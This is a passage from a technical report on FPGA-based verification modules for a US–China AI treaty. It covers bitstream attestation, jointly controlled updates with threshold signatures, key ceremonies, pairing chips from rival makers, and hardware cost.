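The module could also check itself between inspections. Duncan and colleagues cite proposals in which the running design reads the configuration through the internal port, hashes it and compares the result with the expected hash. The port still works when the file is encrypted, so this avoids the conflict between encryption and readback. For a remote check, the inspecting state would send a fresh random number, and the module would include it in the hash so nobody could reuse an old answer. *Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (2022) uses such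 a challenge to measure the bitstream and the programs that run before it.

An altered design could still produce the correct hash by storing the original values of the bits that changed and substituting them during the computation. The largest modification in *Patching FPGAs* would have required about 4 kilobytes for this. Puschner and colleagues similarly conclude that self-tests make an attack harder but do not prevent it. The internal port adds another risk, because a design that can read the configuration through the port can usually rewrite the configuration too.

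A processor on the chip could check the bitstream before the fabric starts. In *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023), the processor hashes the encrypted bitstream and compares the result with a signed value before loading it. An altered bitstream can't fake this check because it isn't running yet. But the vendor also designed the processor and its first start-up program, and both are fixed, so the states would still have to trust the vendor.

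Self-attestation therefore helps detect accidents, such as radiation damage or the wrong version of a file, but it is weak evidence that a capable host has not tampered with the device.

#### A loader built by the other state

The last option is to store the agreed bitstream in a separate loader, instead of the chip's ordinary memory, and have the loader check its hash and send it to the FPGA at each start. If the FPGA is American, China could build the loader. The bitstream would survive power cuts, so nobody would have to visit to reload it.

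A loader from one state could send a malicious file, so the other state should be able to check what passes over the wires. Each state could attach its own small chip that only reads the wires, hashes the file as it passes, and keeps the FPGA switched off unless the hash is correct. Either state could then stop the module from starting, which would be obvious to both, but neither could make it start with the wrong circuit without also compromising the other's chip.

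These chips don't need to be fast, because a one-bit port running at 66 MHz, the speed used in the *JustSTART* tests, takes just over a second to load 9.3 megabytes. Even a circuit on a 130-nanometre open FPGA, which both states can inspect thoroughly, could hash the data at that rate if the FPGA had enough logic cells.

The loader must have no network connection. Ender and colleagues warned that their 2020 attack could work remotely if a networked microcontroller loads the FPGA. The states should also seal every other configuration port inside the enclosure, because a file loaded through one of them would bypass the listening chips.

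For the large chip that hashes the traffic, this arrangement is probably the best of the five. If both states can watch the loading wires, they can leave encryption off and keep readback for joint inspections. They would then depend on the enclosure instead of the chip's signature check, which on UltraScale+ does not work without encryption. If they doubt the enclosure will hold, they should enforce signatures and encryption together and accept the loss of external readback. In both cases, the large FPGA's circuits write the file into the cells, and a trojan in those circuits could change the design after every outside check has passed.

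## Deciding who may change the logic after installation

A module that stays in a data centre for ten years will need new logic, because engineers will find flaws in the first version and AI hardware will move to faster links and new network protocols. An FPGA lets the two states update the logic without manufacturing new chips. But anyone who can load new logic can also replace the treaty logic with a circuit that reports false hashes or leaks the host's data, so the states have to agree on who may approve a change.

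### From the vendor's signature to a joint one

A chip's designer normally signs its firmware updates. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer could abuse this power. They suggest revoking the designer's key, so that the chip stops accepting it, and possibly giving the inspecting state the authority to sign updates. In a treaty module, that transfer would let the inspecting state load logic that copies the host's data. Revocation also relies on the designer's own circuits, which could secretly keep accepting the old key.

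FPGA customers sign their own designs, but the vendor may still control the firmware that runs the configuration circuits. Intel describes a co-signing option for Altera's Stratix 10 that makes the chip run this firmware only if both Intel and the chip's owner have signed it. Neither the vendor nor the states could then change the firmware alone, even to repair it.

Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties approve each update to their guarantee processor. The device stores the public keys of *n* approvers. It hashes the proposed update, counts the valid signatures from different approvers and accepts the update if there are at least *k*. The threshold can depend on the type of update, so that replacing the whole system takes more signatures than changing a parameter within an agreed range.

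An update could also change the list of approvers. This is useful when a key needs replacing, but it would let *k* approvers permanently remove the others. Changes to the list should therefore require every approver's signature, with a narrow exception for lost keys.

In their report on international uses, Aarne and Petrie favour a small group of major states or blocs that must all sign. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because a majority might otherwise slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. The drawback is that a new restriction passes only if the approver most willing to take risks agrees to it.

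### How two states can make one signature

A chip can check two separate signatures or a single threshold signature, which the two states can only produce together.

RSA, which many FPGAs support, shows how this works. The signer takes the hash of a file, *h*, raises it to a secret power *d* and keeps the remainder after division by a public number *N*. The chip raises the signature to a public power *e*, and accepts the file if the remainder is *h* again. To share the secret, the states split it into two numbers that add up to *d*. Each raises *h* to its own number, and they multiply the results:

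*h*^*a* × *h*^*b* = *h*^(*a* + *b*) = *h*^*d*

Suppose *N* is 33, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7, and *d* is split into 3 for the United States and 4 for China. Each result below is divided by 33 and only the remainder is kept. For a file whose hash is 4, the United States computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 31, and China computes 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature that the whole key would have given. The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, and accepts the file because this matches the hash. A real *N* may have more than 1,200 digits, so neither state can work out the other's share of *d*.

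To let any two of three holders sign, the key can be split separately for each pair, so each holder stores two numbers. In every version, it is dangerous for the whole key ever to exist in one place. Holders can generate an RSA key jointly without assembling it, but the protocols for doing so are slow and complicated.

A threshold signature works on a chip that can check only one signature but, unlike separate signatures, it doesn't show which holders approved an update. Petrie and Aarne add that proving someone did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

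### Veto, majority or permanent lock

| Rule | Who can block a repair | Who can load a change | If one key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states must sign | Either state | Both states together | No further updates |
| Any two of three holders: the two states and a neutral body | No single holder | Both states, or either one with the neutral body | The other two can still sign |
| Permanent lock | Repair is impossible | Nobody | No effect |

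Requiring both signatures protects each state from the other, but it also lets a cheating host refuse to sign the fix for a flaw it is exploiting. A neutral body could break the deadlock, but it would also be an attractive target, because a state that stole or bought its key could change the logic without anyone else's approval. An international organisation with a few hundred staff may be easier to penetrate than a rival's government.

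Under the two-of-three rule, the host can be outvoted on a change to the logic. If the host knows this has happened, it can still disconnect the module and stop its own traffic, so the rule is most dangerous when the host does not notice the change. The treaty could require a waiting period before new logic is loaded and the host's presence each time it is loaded.

A permanent lock suits the simplest chips, such as one that only compares two outputs. A gateway that handles changing network protocols would probably become obsolete if the states locked its logic. The best rule for the gateway is that both states must sign any change, provided that either state can limit the damage on its own while they argue over the change.

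### What commercial FPGAs can enforce

Many FPGAs store several keys, but usually any one of them is enough to approve a file. AMD's Versal chips have slots for three primary keys, and AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2* shows that the header of each file selects one of them. If each state put its key in a slot, either could sign new logic without the other.

The key slots are more useful as spares. The owner can revoke two of the three keys, according to AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020), but revoking the third leaves the chip unable to start. Anyone who can revoke keys can therefore destroy the module, so revocation needs the same joint control as signing.

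Microchip's PolarFire has a similar limitation. Its owner can store two encryption keys, and Microchip's *Fabric and sNVM Update Protection Locks* explains that an update may use either one. A passcode opens the lock that blocks updates. The delegations could each keep half of the passcode, but any device they typed the halves into would receive the whole passcode. The chip also has permanent locks that make it one-time programmable.

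Altera's Agilex 7 comes closest to what the states need. In the chip's security guide, Intel (2023) describes signature chains, in which a root key authorises another key to sign. A chain delegates authority, so several keys in one chain do not count as independent approvals. The guide's example of a signed file has two separate chains on the firmware but only one on each part of the design. Co-signing therefore protects the firmware, but a single chain can authorise the treaty logic.

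Lattice's MachXO5-NX TDQ family, announced in October 2025, checks signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, as Petrie and Aarne recommend. It also has revocable root keys and protection against loading old versions of the logic. The states would have to ask Lattice whether the chip can require more than one signature. They should also restrict the loading of new cryptographic algorithms after installation, because a new algorithm could weaken the signature check.

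On FPGAs that check one signature, the states can use a threshold key or put the rule in a small permanent chip outside the FPGA. The loading arrangement with two listening chips already comes close to the second option. If each state's chip stores that state's public key and keeps the FPGA switched off until the chip has verified a signature, a file needs both states' approval. The circuit in these chips can be permanent, but they need a little rewritable memory for keys and version numbers. External chips also work with Chinese FPGAs whose bitstream protection is undocumented, and they avoid the difficulty of splitting keys for the newer quantum-resistant methods.

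### From proposal to installed update

For 100 modules, the states could agree on one timetable for routine changes and a faster one for urgent repairs:

| Step | What the delegations do | Routine | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and review | One state submits the new source code and its reasons; both laboratories examine and attack it | 60 days | 5 days |
| Separate builds | Each compiles and checks the files for all the modules | 5 days | 4 days |
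| Joint signing | Both sign the list of approved files | 1 day | 1 day |
| Trial installation | Joint teams update five modules and watch for faults | 14 days | 2 days |
| Full installation | Joint teams update the other 95 | 30 days | 8 days |
| Total | | 110 days | 20 days |

Besides serial numbers and bitstream hashes, the signed list should now include a version number and an expiry date. Meeting the urgent timetable requires three teams that can each update four modules a day.

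Installing an update in stages creates a temporary weakness. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay a stricter version until others have installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. A host could also send hidden traffic through modules that still have the old logic. The inspecting state should therefore choose the order of installation at random and give little notice of each visit.

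A module cannot prove its version just by reporting a number, because old logic could report the new number too. The joint team should watch the file load, read the configuration back if the FPGA allows it, and then put a new signing key in the small key chip. After the installation deadline, the inspecting state rejects any record signed with an old key, so a module that missed the update can no longer produce acceptable records.

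#### Blocking a return to old versions

A signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the file it covers. To stop the host from reloading that file, the listening chips should store the current version number in a counter that only goes up, and refuse any file with a lower number. The Agilex 7 has four such counters with values from 0 to 63, so one counter would last more than 15 years at four updates a year.

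PolarFire chips can refuse old versions of the logic, but Microchip's *Adding User Security Settings to the Bitstream* says that the passcode can bypass this protection. The states should therefore check who can override it. If an update turns out to be worse than the version it replaced, the delegations can sign the old logic again with a higher version number.

### When an authorization runs out

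Some proposals make updates compulsory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI chips should need a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest version allowed, and that the guarantee processor should stop the chip when the licence runs out. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of how long a licence could last.

This gives the approvers a kill switch. If negotiations fail, every device locks. A state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to renew everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current version. With two states, a majority means both, so either one can block the extension as easily as the update. If one signature is enough, a host can extend a version it knows how to cheat.

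Another problem is that one approver could secretly extend the old version for a hidden data centre after all of them have signed a strict update. Aarne and Petrie's remedies include keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs.

A module that only records traffic can avoid most of this. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough when a device only attests to what happened, because each attestation shows which rules were in force. The module can keep hashing after its authorization expires, and the inspecting state can decide whether to accept the records. The data centre then needs no signature to keep running, and the module doesn't need a clock that the host can't slow down.

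The treaty still has to specify what the host must do once its records are no longer acceptable. If nothing changes, a cheating host gains by stalling, but requiring the host to disconnect the data centre would give the inspecting state a reason to stall. One compromise is to slow the data centre's connection. Copying out a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second and 93 days at one megabit a second. The slower link can still carry about 600 text replies at once, but a limit that low would ruin a commercial service, so the states might settle on a higher one combined with more inspections.

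### A serious flaw and a missing signature

Suppose the inspecting state's laboratory finds that the hash circuit skips the last eight bytes of packets of one unusual length. A host could hide data in those bytes, and every hash would still match. By sending a million such packets a second, the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 35 hours.

The inspecting state reports the flaw, and two days later the host's laboratory confirms it. By the ninth day both delegations have compiled the same repaired files. The host then withholds its signature, saying the repair changes the timing of the hashes and could leak its customers' data. This may be a sincere concern or a way to keep using the flaw, and the inspecting state cannot tell which.

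Even without the dispute, the urgent timetable takes 20 days, far too slow for a leak that takes 35 hours. The states need a faster response than a repair. They could sign a restricted version of the logic in advance and store it in the loader. This version might forward only packets of one common length, which would avoid the flaw but be less efficient. Either state could switch to it without the other's further agreement, because both would already have approved it.

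The restricted version resembles the "baseline ruleset" in the two reports by Aarne and Petrie, a restrictive set of rules that a device falls back on when its current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie warn that if the baseline has a flaw, nobody can force users to patch it. The states should therefore renew the restricted version with every update and keep the slow link for flaws that affect both versions.

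What happens next depends on the signing rule:

- If both states must sign, the module stays in restricted mode while they negotiate. The host loses some capacity, which gives it a reason to settle. An inspecting state could invent flaws to cause such losses, so its right to impose the restriction alone should end after perhaps 30 days unless independent experts confirm the flaw.
- If any two of three holders can sign, the neutral body can approve the repair on the tenth day, and the teams can finish by the twentieth. But if the host was right about the leak, the vote installs it.
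- If the states locked the FPGA permanently, they have to build and install 100 replacement modules.

Experts who hold no key could still help under the two-signature rule by measuring the timing of the repaired circuit and publishing the result. This would make a baseless refusal to sign harder to defend.

### Replacing part of the circuit

Many FPGAs support partial reconfiguration, which replaces one region of the circuit while the rest keeps running. The states could keep the hashing circuit fixed and replace only the part that reads a particular network protocol. On Intel's chips, the signed base design loads first, and the signed partial file must match it. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* also describes a check that the new part uses only the cells and wires authorised for it.

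Intel's chips can recognise separate owners for the two regions, but they don't require both owners to approve a change. The main owner signs the fixed region, and either owner may sign the replaceable one. If the host held the second key, it could change the replaceable region without the inspecting state's approval. Circuits on the same chip also share a power supply, so a newly loaded circuit might pick up information about its neighbours from small changes in voltage, even with no wire between them.

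Partial loading has little benefit for a treaty module, because reloading a whole FPGA takes seconds and a gateway can pause for that long during a joint visit. It would also complicate the listening chips' work, since they release the FPGA only after checking a complete file. The states would do better to disable it and put predictable changes, such as new link speeds, in a table of settings with fixed limits.

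### Ceremonies, lost keys and new keys

The best-known example of shared key control is the root key that authenticates the top level of the internet's domain name system, which turns names into network addresses. ICANN, which coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two American sites. At least three of the seven trusted volunteers assigned to each site must help unlock a device. Staff follow a published script, and anyone can watch the ceremony online.

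Treaty delegations could copy the script, the cameras and the public record from ICANN's key ceremonies. The political problem is harder, because the root key belongs to one organisation and the volunteers are not rivals. Each state should therefore keep its key in its own device and bring the device to the ceremony, where both states sign the same printed hash. They should also plan for interruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when ICANN had to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only.

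If every key holder must take part, one holder's mistake can block the whole process. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election because one of its three trustees had lost a private key. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the new election, it allowed any two of the three trustees to decrypt the result, and it promised them clearer written procedures.

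The states can get the same protection and keep their vetoes by dividing each state's key among its own officials. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing a key in a given year. If each state has one holder, the chance that at least one state loses its key is about 4%. If each state has five holders and any three can sign, that chance falls to about 1 in 6,400, assuming the losses are independent. A state could still pretend to have lost its key, so the treaty should treat an unexplained loss like a refusal to sign.

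Keys also need planned replacement. ICANN had to create a new root key after it upgraded the devices that held the old one. It published the new key on 11 January 2025, and the servers that look up names had to observe it for 30 days before trusting it automatically. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* scheduled the switch to the new key for 11 October 2026. Slides presented at DNS-OARC, a forum for domain name system operators, put the revocation of the old key in January 2027. By July 2026, more than 95% of the servers that report their status had adopted the new key.

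A treaty could use a similar overlap. The old keys would approve the new ones, both would work for a few months, and the listening chips would then reject the old keys. With only 100 modules, joint teams could visit all of them before the old keys expired, whereas ICANN has to rely on operators around the world.

### Leaving the treaty

Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw after giving notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. An AI treaty should keep the modules running during the notice period. Otherwise, a host could announce its withdrawal and start undeclared work the same day. Neither state should be able to change the logic alone then, although both could still sign an urgent repair together.

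When verification ends, the host will want to be sure that none of its data leaves with the module, and the inspecting state will want to be sure that nobody can use the signing key to forge earlier records. The delegations can prepare for this by signing a closing file when they install the module. On the final day, a joint team loads this file, which clears the memory and makes the small chip erase its key. The team then destroys any part that has stored the host's data.

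A host might instead expel the inspectors without notice. It could then attack the module for as long as it liked, and only the enclosure's tamper sensors would protect the key. The inspecting state should stop accepting new records as soon as it loses access. It should also keep its own dated copies of all earlier records, which the host could not alter even with a stolen key.

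## Pairing an American and a Chinese FPGA in one module

The states could put two FPGAs in every module, one American and one Chinese, instead of looking for a single chip that both accept. Each FPGA runs the treaty logic on the same traffic and signs its own results. A record counts only if both signatures are valid and the results match. Aarne and Petrie, who propose this kind of redundancy, think it works best with two blocs, each of which trusts its own members.

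Arms control experience partly supports this. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the United States and Russia each felt safe enough relying on domestic chips, even though they never agreed on a shared design.

### What one honest chip guarantees

In an American data centre under Chinese inspection, the American chip might sign a false hash to hide undeclared work. The Chinese chip computes the true hash from the same packets, so the two hashes differ and the record does not count. If the Chinese chip invents a record, that record lacks the American chip's signature and does not count either. A false record passes only if both chips give the same false result, so one chip that does exactly what the agreed logic specifies is enough to stop it.

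This argument holds even if China assumes that the American chip is certainly malicious and the United States assumes the same of the Chinese one. The 18% risk calculated earlier for random placement, by contrast, depended on a guess about how many cells an attacker had altered.

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for systems built from several makers' chips. If each of *k* chips has an independent chance *p* of being compromised, at least one is sound with probability 1 − *p*^*k*. Three chips with a 10% risk each give 99.9%. If a state assumes its rival's chip is certain to be compromised, the chance that both chips are compromised equals the risk for its own chip. The rival's chip then adds no protection against false records, but it does no harm either. Aarne and Petrie point out that third countries can also rely on the records unless the two blocs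 collude.

A module with both chips still needs a secure enclosure to protect each chip from tampering after installation. The Chinese chip spends years in an American building, and if the American host extracts its signing key, the host can produce both signatures.

Both chips must also receive the same input. A passive optical splitter can copy the light to each chip, but each needs its own transceiver. Cankaya points out that a transceiver uses a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, so a shared transceiver could feed both chips the same false data.

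#### Only one chip can forward the packets

Both chips can hash the same packets, but only one can clean the headers and pass the packets on. The host's chip should do this, because the inspecting state's chip could otherwise send anything it had read directly to the internet. The inspecting state's chip, here the Chinese one, monitors the output through a second splitter. It can check the contents of every header because the two chips draw the random values jointly.

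The Chinese chip can react to a forbidden packet only after it has left. If stopping the traffic took one millisecond, 12.5 megabytes could get out, a tiny part of a one-terabyte model. Cankaya argues that states in a treaty want to cheat unnoticed, so they are deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds what they expect to gain. By that reasoning, detecting forbidden packets promptly may be enough to deter cheating, even if some get out.

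### Random numbers and keys

The chips can produce random numbers with the commit-and-reveal procedure, combining their values with XOR. One honest chip is again enough, because if its bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the result, whatever the other chip contributes.

A dishonest chip can still refuse to reveal its value. If it receives the honest chip's value first, it can compute the result and fake a fault to get another draw. One retry raises its chance of getting a chosen bit from 1/2 to 3/4. Cankaya and colleagues have the devices generate values in bulk and use them in strict order, which makes a missing value easy to notice. The module should treat a refusal as a disagreement rather than draw again.

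The simplest way to sign records is to give each chip its own key. A joint key, with each chip holding only a share of it, is useful where other equipment accepts only one signature or where the module has to decrypt something.

Mavroudis and colleagues generate such a key with elliptic curves. Each chip picks a secret number and multiplies a fixed point on the curve, *G*, by that number. Anyone can add the results, but working back from them to the secret numbers is impractical. If the chips pick 5 and 9, their public values are 5*G* and 9*G*, and the joint public key is 14*G*, while the private key, 14, never exists in one place.

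The chips must exchange hashes of their public values before the values themselves. Otherwise, a dishonest chip could wait until it received the other chip's value, say 5*G*, and then send 9*G* − 5*G* as its own. The sum would be 9*G*, and only the dishonest chip would hold the private key, 9.

Each chip computes a partial signature, and an outside computer adds the two together. A trojan in one chip can leak that chip's share of the signing key, but the share is useless without the other chip's. Each partial signature uses a fresh secret number, and reusing that number for a different message would reveal the chip's share. The chips therefore refuse any request whose serial number they have already used.

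### Tests with chips from several makers

Mavroudis and colleagues built a working system, Myst, on a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips. They divided the chips into 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. An Artix-7 FPGA passed messages between the chips and the outside computer, and the design did not require trusting that FPGA.

Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing took 517, and these times barely changed as the researchers increased the group size from one chip to ten. The signing time excludes a 169-millisecond preparatory step, which the chips can do in advance. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, because the chips had to exchange more messages. Together, the 40 groups performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. Smartcards are slow, but a treaty module that signs one summary a second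 would not need to be much faster.

The researchers also worked out how many bad chips each arrangement can tolerate. The last row applies their formulas to a module with two chips:

| Arrangement | Chips that can leak their share without exposing the key | Chips that can refuse without stopping the group |
|---|---|---|
| Three chips, all needed | 2 | 0 |
| Three chips, any two needed | 1 | 1 |
| Two chips, both needed | 1 | 0 |

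Adding more groups protects against chips that wear out, but not against a manufacturer's deliberate refusal, because every group contains that manufacturer's chips. Mavroudis and colleagues prioritized secrecy because a refusal is easier to notice than a leak, and the same reasoning suits a treaty module.

*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) proposes a later method that needs only one processor. The method divides a program into blocks and runs two differently written versions of each block, which should give the same result. This could protect signing software on a small processor against some trojans, but it would not help a state that distrusts the whole chip.

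The 2021 proposal was an alternative to SAFER PATH, a scheme that runs the same program on processors from different vendors. Cankaya notes that the SAFER PATH prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA. None of these projects tested FPGAs from rival countries side by side.

### Two chips that read the host's data

Sharing works for keys because each chip can compute with its share alone, but a chip has to read a packet to hash it. Mavroudis and colleagues criticise earlier systems on these grounds, because copying a computation onto several makers' chips does nothing for confidentiality. If each chip has an independent 10% chance of leaking, adding a second chip raises the risk of a leak from 10% to 19%. The increase is probably larger for the American host, because the added chip comes from China, the state it most wants to keep its data from.

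In theory, two chips could hash data that neither can read if each worked on a random-looking share of it. In one common method, the chips exchange four bits for every AND operation. The hash function SHA-3 uses 38,400 AND operations for each 1,088 bits of input, so hashing the traffic on a 100-gigabit-per-second link would require about 14 terabits per second between the chips.

#### A filter on outgoing messages

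A more practical remedy is a filter that the host builds and controls. The Chinese chip's reports reach China only through this filter, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back to remove any message hidden in the light itself. The filter forwards the reports at fixed times, and only if the hashes match those from the American chip. Another splitter returns a copy of the filter's output to the Chinese chip, which stops signing if the filter has changed anything.

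The filter cannot remove every leak. A false hash has 256 bits, enough to carry an encryption key, so the filter must withhold it and send a fixed notice of disagreement instead. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit, but the fault's timing can convey more. A month contains 259 million windows of 10 milliseconds, so the choice of one window can convey about 28 bits, and ten well-timed faults could leak a 256-bit key.

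Signatures could also leak information. The filter can check the Chinese chip's signature but cannot compute it without the key, so the signing method should allow only one valid signature for each message, as with the small signing chip described earlier.

Even a correct hash can reveal a short message. Cankaya and colleagues consider an inspecting state that guesses likely texts, hashes them and looks for a match. With a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the state could recover a sequence of up to six tokens (words or parts of words) within a month if each token had 1,000 plausible choices. Hashing 100 packets together makes this guessing impractical.

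The filter also has no effect on radio signals, changes in power consumption or data stored inside the Chinese chip. The host needs to shield the module and should never let a used chip leave the building intact.

### Comparing results without a shared comparator

Aarne and Petrie's device needs a circuit to compare the two chips' outputs, but neither state would let the other build that circuit. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures supplied by different blocs.

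A module that only records traffic does not need this circuit. Each chip signs its results, both states receive both sets, and each state compares them on its own computers. Nothing inside the module can hide a mismatch or a missing signature from either state. Each signed message should include a sequence number and the hash of the previous message, so that nobody can remove a message unnoticed.

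This also partly solves Cankaya's alarm problem. If the host cuts the fibre, the inspecting state will notice that signatures are missing, though it won't be able to tell from this who caused the interruption.

Comparing results elsewhere may be too slow if the module has to block traffic immediately. Each state could instead install its own switch on the link, in series, so that traffic passes only if both switches let it through. But this would let the inspecting state shut down the data centre's connection, so a host would probably accept it only if after-the-fact detection proved inadequate.

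### One record from arrival to signature

Suppose a record contains 100 outgoing packets of 200 bytes each, or 160,000 bits, on a 100-gigabit link. Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond buffer window as an example and cite a SHA-3 circuit on an older AMD FPGA that processes about 34 gigabits a second. Assume the Chinese chip's hash circuit runs at half that speed and the record is the first in its window.

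| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A splitter sends the first packet's light to both chips |
| 1.6 microseconds | The last of the 100 packets arrives |
| 5 microseconds | The American chip finishes its hash |
| 10 microseconds | The Chinese chip finishes its hash |
| 10 milliseconds | A marker packet closes the window, and the chips tell each other which records arrived damaged |
| 10 to 20 milliseconds | The American chip releases the cleaned packets on a fixed schedule, and the Chinese chip checks them |
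| 20 milliseconds | The filter compares the two hashes and forwards them |
| 1 second | Each chip signs a summary of all the hashes from that second |
| Shortly afterwards | Both states check the signatures and note when they arrived |

At full load, the link carries 625,000 such records a second, so signing a summary is much easier than signing every record. The chips' difference in speed does not matter here, because both finish their hashes long before the window closes.

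Differences between the two chips' clocks could make them produce different hashes even when both are working correctly. Two quartz clocks that are each accurate to 50 parts per million can drift apart by a microsecond in 10 milliseconds, and about 60 packets arrive in a microsecond. If each chip closed the window by its own clock, the two could assign those packets to different records. The host's equipment should therefore insert the marker packets, and both chips should count packets from the last marker. If one chip misses a packet, its count is wrong only until the next marker.

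Over a day, the same drift adds up to almost nine seconds. This is another reason to let each state's computers record arrival times instead of having the chips add timestamps. The states would have to allow for small differences between their recorded times, because the signals may travel different distances.

The module also needs an automatic rule for transmission errors. If a receiver gets one bit in a trillion wrong, it damages a packet about every ten seconds. The packet's checksum normally reveals the damage, so the module can drop the whole record, and ordinary network software will send the data again. A dishonest chip could falsely report damage and use the resulting delays to send a signal, so the states should limit how many records can be dropped.

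### When the chips disagree

Either state can force a mismatch. The American chip can sign a wrong hash, the filter can hold back a correct one, or the Chinese chip can stop signing. With only two chips there is no majority, so a mismatch does not show which chip was wrong.

Some patterns help to separate faults from sabotage. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues explain that manufacturing defects are permanent and random errors in operation last one clock cycle, and that both can occur anywhere in a circuit. An attacker places a trojan where it will be useful, and it may act for several cycles before it becomes dormant again. The states could use these differences in an agreed procedure:

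1. The filter stores the mismatched hash, and the host keeps the packets.
2. A joint team takes both to a closed room, where a computer tests simple explanations. It flips each of the 160,000 bits in turn and removes each of the 100 packets in turn, to see whether any change produces the other hash. It reports only yes or no.
3. If no explanation fits, the team replays the packets to both chips and to an unused spare of each model. If a spare gives the same wrong result, the cause is probably in the chip's design or production batch, not a random defect.
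4. Any mismatch that remains unexplained counts against a fixed allowance.

The allowance is necessary because a trojan that acts once, after counting clock ticks for months, may look like a radiation error. Suppose tests show that a healthy module has one unexplained mismatch a year. Among 100 healthy modules, chance alone would produce a module with three or more mismatches in the same month about once every nine years. The probability that a given module would have five in one month is about 1 in 32 million. Three mismatches in a month could therefore trigger a closer investigation, and five would be strong evidence of a serious defect or sabotage.

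The inspecting state can tolerate a small allowance of unexplained mismatches. Even if there were 100 a year and each concealed a full record of forbidden data, the host would smuggle out only 2 megabytes a year. The allowance is more dangerous for the host, because 100 well-timed faults could leak about ten encryption keys. The host should therefore keep long-lived keys out of the traffic that the module reads.

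Cankaya and colleagues suggest injecting false failures to obscure the signals that a host could send by faking hardware faults. The host's filter could use the same method against the Chinese chip, but each false failure would use up some of the allowance.

The investigation may create another dispute, because China will want to examine a failed Chinese chip at home and the chip may contain American data. The joint team could instead examine it inside the closed room while the Chinese laboratory studies unused chips from the same batch.

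A third chip from a neutral country would allow a majority vote. Cankaya recommends at least three independent systems for the secure cluster that reruns the declared work: one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. In a gateway, however, a third chip would be one more device reading all the traffic. The host can accept a third chip more easily in a small, guarded cluster than in every module.

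### What the two chips still share

Pairing protects against a false record only if the same cause cannot corrupt both chips. They may share more than their different labels suggest:

| Shared part | How both chips could fail | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The same mistake produces matching wrong hashes | Two teams write the logic separately from one specification |
| Compiler | Software such as Yosys adds the same flaw to both circuits | Each state uses a different program for synthesis |
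| Chip architecture | A Chinese chip modelled on an American one repeats its weaknesses | Choose less similar models and attack both in the laboratory |
| Foundry | One factory adds a trojan to both chips | Use different foundries |
| Board, clock and power supply | One disturbance upsets both chips | Separate boards, clocks and power supplies |

The shared source code is probably the most likely problem, because it can cause a failure without an attacker. If it contained the flaw described earlier, which skips the last eight bytes of some packets, both chips would produce the same wrong hash. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the code that all their chips run would remove the security guarantee. Cankaya likewise warns against sharing too much code between devices that check each other.

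Writing the logic twice reduces this risk but makes innocent disagreements between the two versions more likely. The specification would have to settle every detail that affects a hash, such as how to group packets and what to do with an incomplete record. The states should run both versions on large amounts of test traffic before installing them. Two teams could still misunderstand the same ambiguous sentence in the specification.

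A shared foundry is a less direct threat. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing different suppliers' devices to expose back doors that are not coordinated. A Taiwanese foundry that made both chips could coordinate its changes, but it would be difficult to make two different circuits produce the same false hash. Stealing both signing keys would be easier, because whoever had them could sign any record.

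On a shared circuit board, the host could disturb both chips through the power supply, or one chip might learn the other's key from small changes in voltage. Separate boards with their own power supplies would make both attacks harder. The chips could even sit in separate enclosures joined only by optical fibres, with each state building the enclosure that protects its own chip's key. The host would then have to inspect the foreign enclosure for hidden transmitters before the inspecting state seals it.

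## Measuring the cost in speed, area and power against fixed chips

An FPGA that hashes a data centre's traffic is larger, slower and less efficient than an ASIC built for the same job, and pairing two in every module doubles the cost. The difference hardly matters for some of the module's functions, but for others it determines how much traffic the module can check, or whether an FPGA can do the work.

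### Why a changeable circuit costs more

In an ASIC, an XOR gate is a handful of transistors connected to its neighbours by plain metal wires. On an FPGA, the same gate occupies a whole lookup table with up to 64 bits of memory, and it needs switches to reach other cells and more memory to set them. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, calculated from a model of one Xilinx chip that lookup tables and flip-flops take up only 3.4% of the fabric. Nearly all the rest makes the connections programmable, which an ASIC does not need, so an FPGA should be at least 100 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 29 times as large.

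The switches also slow the signals. *Pipeline-Stage-Resolved Timing Characterization* (Darvishi, 2025) reports that signals in realistic FPGA designs often spend two to five times as long in the wiring as in the logic. Longer wires and extra switches also take more energy to charge each time a signal changes.

Fixed blocks, such as memories and multipliers, avoid most of this overhead because only their connections are programmable.

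### What the comparisons found

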